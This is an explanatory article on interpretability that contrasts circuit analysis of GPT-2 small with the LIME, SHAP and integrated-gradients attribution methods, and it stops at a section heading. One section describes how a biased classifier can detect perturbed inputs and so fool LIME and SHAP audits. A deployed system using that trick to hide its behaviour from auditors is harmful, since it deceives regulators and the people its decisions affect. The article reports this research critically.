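# Finding the circuit behind a behaviour in a small transformer, compared with local attribution by LIME and SHAP

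## What circuits and local attributions are

Circuit analysis and local attribution are two ways of explaining what a neural network does. In circuit analysis, researchers take one pattern in the network's outputs, look for the internal parts that produce it, and work out what procedure those parts carry out. Local attribution scores how much each piece of the input, such as each word of a sentence, contributed to one output, without examining the network's internal parts. The best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017 and apply to nearly any predictive model. Circuit analysis came a few years later, and most of it now concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

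Circuit researchers often study GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as most readers would.

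### One sentence through a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the sentence above splits into fourteen, one for each of its thirteen words and one for the comma. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, called the *embedding*, and adds another learned vector that depends only on the token's position. The two occurrences of "John" therefore enter the model as different vectors.

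These fourteen vectors pass through twelve layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it, rather than overwriting the vector. The running sum at each position is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel between layers, because it does no processing of its own and what one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

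Each layer makes two updates. The first comes from twelve *attention heads* working in parallel, which move information between positions. Take the final "to", where the model has to predict the next word. From the vector there a head computes a query, and from the vector at that position and at every earlier one it computes a key. The dot products of the query with the keys, rescaled and put through a softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one), give the attention weights $A_{t,s}$: how much position $t$ draws on position $s$. The head then adds to the residual stream at $t$ the vector

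$$W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V\, x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that settle what the head copies and in what form it adds the copy. The sum stops at $t$ because GPT-2 is a *decoder-only* transformer: a position can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones.

The second update comes from an *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron). One matrix expands each position's 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinear function acts on each of these, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768. The 3,072 intermediate units are the layer's neurons. The layer treats each position separately, so information from an earlier word can affect the answer only through an attention head. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, for example that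 "Obama" often follows "Barack". Its prediction for the Mary sentence would depend only on the final "to".

After the twelfth layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position (a similar rescaling, called *layer normalisation*, comes before every update) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces 50,257 scores called *logits*, one per token in the vocabulary, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference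 compares only the two names, so the scores of those other words don't affect it.

The final vector at "to" is therefore the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, or 157 terms if we leave out constant biases. The unembedding is linear, so if we hold the last rescaling factor fixed, the logit difference also splits into 157 contributions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts this additive flow among the main reasons why transformers are suited to analysis part by part. However, the split does not settle which parts matter, because a head can contribute almost nothing to the logits directly and still be essential if a later head depends on what it added.

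### Circuits and algorithms

A *behaviour* is a pattern in a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. Wang and colleagues made their inputs by filling fifteen sentence templates, each in two name orders, with random names, places and objects. The pattern was that the model gave a higher probability to the name of the person who receives something, the indirect object, than to the name of the person who gives it.

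A *component* is any part of the model that researchers can change separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. An *edge* is a connection from one component's output to another's input. Edges in a transformer can skip layers. For example, a head in layer nine can receive the output of a head in layer two directly, because both use the same residual stream.

A *circuit* is the subset of components and edges that someone claims produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues test such a claim by replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, running the model, and reading off the logits. If the circuit does produce the behaviour, the right name should still have a higher logit than the wrong one. Their circuit for the Mary sentences contains 26 of the 144 attention heads. Most of those heads matter at only one or two token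 positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

Researchers have used the word "circuit" more loosely than this definition suggests, so two circuits reported for the same behaviour can be quite different kinds of object. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced circuits for image models in *Zoom In*. Their nodes were features, meaning neurons or directions in a layer's activation space, and their edges were the weights between those features. Wang and colleagues note that their own nodes are coarser, and Barez and colleagues allow both kinds. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, add that a circuit should be minimal, containing only the parts that the task needs.

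An *algorithm* is the sequence of steps that a circuit is said to carry out, stated so that it predicts outputs on new inputs. For the Mary sentences, Wang and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They match these steps to three main groups of heads. The first group detects that a name has occurred before, the second makes later heads attend less to the repeated name, and the third copies the remaining name to the output.

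The algorithm predicts how the model should complete a new sentence, which a list of 26 heads does not. If Mary gives the drink, the answer should change to "John", and if a third person gives it, no name repeats and the algorithm has no single answer. Outputs alone cannot show that the model uses this algorithm. Wang and colleagues also describe the task as choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause, and on their templates that rule gives the same answers as the rule about repeated names. A model following the subject rule would need some grasp of grammatical subjects but no detector of duplicates. Evidence from inside the model favours the repetition rule, because some heads respond to repeated tokens and removing those heads changes the answer.

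### Local attribution, and two differences that people often merge

A *local attribution* is a set of scores, one per input feature, for a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. For one patient, sneezing and headache have scores that count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue has a score that counts against it. A doctor can compare this explanation with what she knows. LIME computes the scores by altering the input many times and recording how the prediction changes, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

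For the Mary sentence, LIME in its original form for text would return at most eleven weights, one for each distinct word. Both occurrences of "John" share a weight, so no weight can express that John occurs twice, which is the fact the three-step algorithm depends on. An attribution that scores each token separately could show that the second "John" pushes the model towards "Mary", but not whether the model does this by detecting a repetition or by finding a grammatical subject.

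Explanations of a model differ in whether they describe the influence of its inputs or the mechanism inside it, and in whether they cover a single input or a whole class. All four combinations exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts local attribution, which answers "Why did my model make this particular decision?", with mechanistic research, which aims to explain how the model solves a general class of problems. This is a fair summary of what motivated each line of research, but it combines the two differences.

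Scores for inputs can cover more than one case. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a procedure, SP-LIME, that selects a small, varied set of individual explanations to give a picture of the whole model. A separate procedure is needed because, as the same paper warns, an explanation that holds near one input may fail elsewhere, and a feature that matters overall may be irrelevant in a given case. Conversely, an account of internal mechanism can concern a single prompt. Barez and colleagues distinguish "capability" circuits, which have to reproduce a behaviour over a dataset, from "query-level" circuits, which trace how internal features lead to the output on one input. The Mary circuit is a capability circuit. Much recent work on larger models is query-level, and is closer in scope to LIME than to the Mary circuit.

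Keeping these differences separate guards against two mistakes. The first is to think that averaging attributions over all 100,000 Mary sentences reveals the mechanism. The average can show with confidence that the names matter and the shop does not, but it shows nothing about how the model computes its answer. The second is to trace the computation on one sentence and assume that the model handles other sentences the same way.

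Circuit analysis and local attribution also overlap. One can apply an attribution formula to a head or a neuron instead of a word, as Barez and colleagues note, and circuit researchers routinely do this to find candidate components.

### Where the terms came from

In the 2010s, interpretability research in machine learning mostly studied image classifiers, usually by producing saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes this setting in its history of the field. LIME and SHAP date from the same decade and belong to the same broad family of methods. Doubts about the family grew towards the end of the decade. Different methods gave substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some proved insensitive to the model's parameters, although an explanation of a model should depend on them.

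Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he has confirmed that he wanted a name to set circuit analysis apart from saliency methods. The Circuits programme began in March 2020 with *Zoom In* and studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that hosted it, described the plan as going through the model neuron by neuron. Olah and colleagues found, for instance, a car detector whose weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. They argued that such claims are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

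After Olah and several collaborators moved to the AI company Anthropic, the programme turned to transformers in a December 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The paper compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and Saphra and Wiegreffe identify this comparison as the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest models they could, language models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, which they admitted they understood much less well.

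In this literature, "small" models range from one or two layers up to GPT-2 small. Researchers train some of the smallest on a single artificial task. One such transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, as Sharkey and colleagues remark. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and was trained on ordinary English text. It is much smaller than GPT-3, from 2020, which has 96 layers, but its behaviours are recognisably those of a language model, and its 144 attention heads are few enough to test one at a time.

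Researchers do not agree on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The strictest covers only work that establishes causal mechanisms inside the network, in practice by changing internal activations and observing the effect. A broader use covers any study of a model's internals, even one that only plots attention weights. The other two uses are social. One refers to the community that grew up around Olah's programme and the field of AI safety, and the other to interpretability research in general. Researchers in natural language processing had studied neurons and attention in language models for years before 2021, and some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their results.

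Newer definitions mostly try to restore a technical sense, but they do not agree. Barez and colleagues require work to engage with the model's internals and make causal claims. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require the network's computations to be translated into algorithms that people can understand, but do not insist on intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are causal and falsifiable and that refer to things actually present in the model. The strictest definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe report requires a complete causal path from input to output, which they note would exclude most of the field's early work. The Mary circuit would have trouble meeting this definition, because Wang and colleagues included only attention heads in their account, yet the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

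## Explaining one prediction from its inputs with LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP score the parts of an input by altering the input and recording how one number in the model's output changes. That number is usually the probability of one class for a classifier, and it can be the probability of one next token or a logit difference for a language model. Integrated gradients, another widely used method, scores inputs using derivatives, so it needs access to the network itself.

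### LIME fits a simple model around one input

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It assumes that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly close to one input. To explain how a model classifies a text $x$, Ribeiro and colleagues take these steps:

1. Represent the text as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. Changing a one to a zero means deleting that word.
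2. Generate many altered texts by deleting random words, varying at random how many words to delete.
3. Run the model on every altered text $z$ and record the output $f(z)$.
4. Give each altered text the weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D(x,z)$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts $f(z)$ from the row of ones and zeros $z'$, with at most $K$ words having a slope other than zero. The fit minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$.

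The $K$ slopes are the explanation. The procedure took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees and 5,000 altered inputs. It took about ten minutes for the Inception image classifier, where patches of similar pixels replace words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of posts held out from training, yet for one post LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

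The explanation can only use the units that the user chose in the first step. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of present and absent patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model may also be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no small set of slopes describes it well. LIME can at least detect this second problem by measuring how closely the linear model matches the original on the altered inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user that measurement.

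### SHAP divides the prediction among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from cooperative game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the input features and the earnings are the model's output.

Let $v(S)$ be the output when the model has only the features in the set $S$. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

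$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three axioms:

- *Local accuracy*: the scores, added to the output with no features, give the model's actual output.
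- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME's weights and its limit of $K$ words are rules of thumb, so its slopes generally violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

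The cost of an exact calculation doubles with every feature. The Mary sentence has fourteen tokens and therefore $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ subsets, which is feasible, but a hundred-token prompt has about $10^{30}$. One remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derived by finding the settings under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values. It drops the limit on the number of features and gives a subset containing $s$ of $M$ features the weight

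$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

Kernel SHAP gives large weights to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the input features, whereas LIME favours only those close to the full input. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the fitted linear model to match the original model exactly on both.

### What to put in place of a missing word

The formula needs $v(S)$, but a model cannot run on an input with missing features, so the value function has to fill them in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to do this. An *interventional* value function draws the missing features from background data, regardless of the features that remain. A *conditional* one draws them from inputs that agree with the remaining features. A *single-reference* one inserts a fixed value.

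If the second "John" is missing from the Mary sentence, an interventional fill could replace it with any word from the background data, such as "yellow". A conditional fill would mostly supply names and pronouns, and a fixed reference might be a blank token. Each choice compares the sentence with something different. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when features are independent, and the words in a sentence are never independent of each other.

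Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but these are hard to estimate, so their practical methods assume that features are independent. Realistic fills can also give a large score to a feature the model never uses, because that feature carries information about one the model does use. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which fill to use, since it settles how to divide the output only after $v$ is fixed.

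### Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input measures how much a tiny change in that input would affect the output. It can be zero even where the input was decisive. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1.

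Their remedy is to choose a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of any signal, move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the flat function this gives a score of 1. In general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total of the scores within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$. For text they recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline and score each word through its embedding. No real word has an all-zero embedding, so the path runs through vectors that do not correspond to any text.

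Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ on a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for example with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the numbers can be changed from their baseline values to their input values. In either order, the second change raises the output from 0 to 1, so each number gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

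### A worked example: adding modulo 113

We can calculate the attributions exactly for a model that adds two numbers modulo 113. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the model always outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. For example, it outputs 7 for 50 and 70. The model scores 1 if it outputs the right answer for the original pair and 0 otherwise, and a number drawn at random from 0 to 112 replaces any missing input.

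With both numbers present, the score is 1. If $b$ is missing, the model adds a random number to $a$ and reaches the original answer only if that number happens to equal $b$, which has probability $1/113$. The same holds if $a$ is missing or if both are. The Shapley value of $a$ averages over the two possible orders. When $a$ arrives first, the score stays at $1/113$, and when it arrives second, the score rises from $1/113$ to 1:

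$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{113} - \tfrac{1}{113}\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{113}\right) = \tfrac{56}{113} \approx 0.496$$

By symmetry $\phi_b$ is the same. A linear surrogate in the style of LIME, fitted to the four cases with equal weights, also has a slope of $56/113$ for each number:

| Numbers kept | Model's average score | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/113 | −27/113 |
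| $a$ only | 1/113 | 29/113 |
| $b$ only | 1/113 | 29/113 |
| Both | 1 | 85/113 |

The surrogate is off by $28/113$ in every case and explains two thirds of the variance. LIME's closeness weights would steepen the slopes for $a$ and $b$ equally, but no linear surrogate can fit all four points exactly. A linear surrogate leaves out the interaction, which is the effect of having both numbers beyond the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley interaction is $1 - \tfrac{1}{113} - \tfrac{1}{113} + \tfrac{1}{113} = 112/113$. Neither number helps without the other, but two equal scores cannot show this, because a function that added two independent contributions of $56/113$ would get the same scores.

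These values are both $56/113$ for all 12,769 possible inputs, so averaging over inputs does not change them. They are also the same for every model that adds correctly. One such model could be a lookup table with 12,769 stored answers. Another could use sines and cosines, as a small transformer trained on this task does. Each altered input is also a valid pair of numbers, so the two models give the same output for it. Because LIME and SHAP use only these outputs, they cannot distinguish the two models.

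This follows from how the methods are designed. Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom called *implementation invariance*, which says that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should receive equal attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. The axiom makes sense for dividing credit among inputs, but it rules out learning the algorithm from the attributions. Integrated gradients also satisfies the axiom, but its path runs between the embeddings of actual numbers, where two networks that agree on every valid pair may differ. Its scores for the lookup table and the trigonometric model could therefore differ, but the difference would still not describe either algorithm.

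The Shapley values also depend heavily on what replaces a missing number. If the replacement is 0 instead of a random number, the inputs 50 and 63, whose sum is 0 modulo 113, both have a Shapley value of zero, although changing either number alone changes the answer. The model computes $0+0$ when both are missing and gets the right answer by accident, but it gets the wrong answer when only one is missing. Each number therefore lowers the score by 1 if it arrives first and raises it by 1 if it arrives second, and these effects average to zero.

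### A biased model can hide from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which often look nothing like real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that exploits this difference. In its scenario, a company wants to use a discriminatory classifier that a regulator will examine with LIME or SHAP. The company trains a detector to distinguish real inputs from altered ones, then applies the biased rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to altered ones.

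Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), crime in 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German credit applicants. The biased rule used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. The harmless rule used an unrelated feature, which they added to the first two datasets and chose from the existing data in the third. The attack succeeded on an individual case if the explanation ranked the unrelated feature first instead of race or gender.

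| Dataset | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

When the harmless rule combined two unrelated features, the attack removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking less often, in 67% of cases for COMPAS and 71% for the communities data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which tends to spread the scores over several features. The systems built to evade SHAP also made the same decisions as the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of held-out real cases, depending on the dataset, compared with all of them for the systems built to evade LIME.

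The result covers LIME and Kernel SHAP on tabular data, against an adversary who knows which method the regulator will use. Slack and colleagues did not test gradient-based methods. The attack also depends on detecting altered inputs. In the modular addition example, every altered input is also an ordinary input, so the detector could not tell the two apart. Sentences with words deleted are much easier to recognise as altered.

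In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and proposed a defence that multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination kept identifying race until the detector was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.75. Its performance then declined more gradually than LIME's. However, they tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately. An attacker who knew about the combination could train a detector for it, and they leave that test to future work.

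### Some saliency maps barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of whether saliency maps for image classifiers change when the model changes. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

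Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed as the researchers destroyed the weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

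After randomisation, the integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird in the photograph, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have mistaken the random network's explanation for a real one.

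The main experiments did not include LIME or SHAP, so they are not evidence against either. LIME and Kernel SHAP compute their scores from the model's outputs, so they cannot be insensitive to the model in the way that guided backpropagation is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scores from DeepLift SHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP for neural networks, changed when the weights were randomised. The scores from the other methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified also changed.

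Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned even the verdict on guided backpropagation. A standard test image contains one centred object, which a correct map should highlight. If a random network's map also highlights it, the two maps will match through no fault of the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, the model had to determine whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. In another, it was given two photographs side by side and had to classify the one from a particular group. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the correct region.

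Their reply weakens the case against one method, but it also makes the test less useful. If both plain gradients and guided backpropagation can pass, passing gives little reason to trust either. Failing on a task where the correct map should change is still a good reason to reject a method.

### Methods disagree, and users have no settled way to choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy pushed the prediction towards refusal according to one explanation and away from it according to another.

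Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since a LIME slope and a Shapley value are different quantities. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and used them to compare six methods across four datasets and eight models. They found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers were ones in which participants described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or admitted they had no way of resolving disagreements between methods.

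In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features for a model of loan risk. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between their orderings of those eight was only 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few features, that is statistically indistinguishable from chance. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned their home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

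Such conflicts need not mean that one method is wrong. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work showing that eight attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate a model with a simpler one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the approximation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The $\min$ function supports this conclusion, since both answers follow correctly from different definitions. But choosing axioms does not tell the data scientist with the loan refusal whether the bankruptcy counted against the applicant.

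Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind scores, including the baseline, the value function and the distribution of altered inputs. This would make it easier to find out why scores conflict. Correlated features will still cause problems, because LIME and SHAP often treat features as independent when they are not, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. They also note that equally accurate classifiers can produce quite different rankings on the same data. That is less clearly a fault, because the models may really rely on different features.

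### Theorems on what the scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues make the most general criticism in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). They asked whether attribution scores show how a model would behave if a feature changed slightly. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval, and would naturally take a positive score for income to mean that more income would help.

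Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The case of a single feature shows why this causes trouble. Completeness forces the score to be

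$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ comes from the baseline. Now keep the model fixed near $x$ and change it far away, at other values that the baseline includes. The average can move to any number, and the score moves with it, while the model's behaviour near $x$ stays exactly the same. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this also works with many features: for any behaviour near $x$ and any score, there is a model that has both. One model can therefore rise with income and another fall with it while income has the same score in both.

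They state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose someone uses only the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

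and a coin toss already achieves a total of 1. The theorem assumes that the input is continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. For words the first is less straightforward, because a word has no slightly larger neighbour, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to features with more than a few distinct values.

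This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain baselines the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment.

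The theorem does not cover LIME, plain gradients or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), but the experiments included all three. They did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the questions were about small changes and these methods depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. On images they did no better than SHAP.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy their axioms, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these axioms do not guarantee an answer to questions about local change. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is not quite right. A Shapley value still correctly divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline, but treating it as a forecast of what happens when a feature changes is a mistake.

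*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for relying on complicated functions and for offering no way forward. It proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. The second criticism is not entirely fair, because Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs can test whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects a prediction. Provided the output cannot change too abruptly, the test would detect an effect of the specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the approach suits narrow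 questions.

### Adapting attribution to language models

Much of the recent work tries to make attribution fit text better. LIME and SHAP explain a single number, but a language model produces long and varied answers. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that the older methods suit fixed tasks with standard answers. For open-ended text, it proposes a gradient-inspired measure that needs no access to the model's internals.

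*DMDIntel* (2026) introduces another way of scoring tokens and compares it with SHAP and integrated gradients on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. On an example of hate speech, the new method ranked all five words from a reference list in its top nine for both models. SHAP also found several of the listed words, along with some plausible words that were not on the list. Agreement with such a list shows that an explanation looks sensible, but it shows what the model relied on only if the list reflects the model's computation. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difficulty with judging saliency maps by eye.

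Scores for combinations of words can show what single-input scores missed in the modular addition example. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases in BERT, an earlier language model, using Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. In the addition example, an interaction score of $112/113$ would show that the model needs both numbers together. The lookup table and the trigonometric model would still have the same interaction score, because it is calculated from the same four outputs.

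## Choosing a behaviour and locating the parts that produce it

To tell apart two models that give the same outputs, researchers have to change one component's activation while the model runs and measure the effect on the answer. The result depends on four things they choose beforehand: the behaviour, the pairs of prompts to compare, the score for the output, and the value that replaces the original activation.

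### A narrow behaviour that the model performs reliably

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) that the choice of dataset is part of any claim about a behaviour. A circuit that explains how GPT-2 small completes fifteen sentence templates may not explain how it chooses names in a novel.

Narrow datasets also make the experiments easier to run. Patching usually copies an activation from one position in a prompt to the same position in another, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. For the Mary sentences, Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses only years that split into two tokens, as 1732 splits into "17" and "32", and so excludes 1700, which is a single token.

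The model should perform the behaviour reliably, because a patch can only break or restore an answer that the model normally gets right. GPT-2 small is poor at arithmetic, so Hanna and colleagues designed a sentence that naturally involves comparing numbers. For *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) searched a dataset of code for text that a four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer one.

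### Contrast pairs

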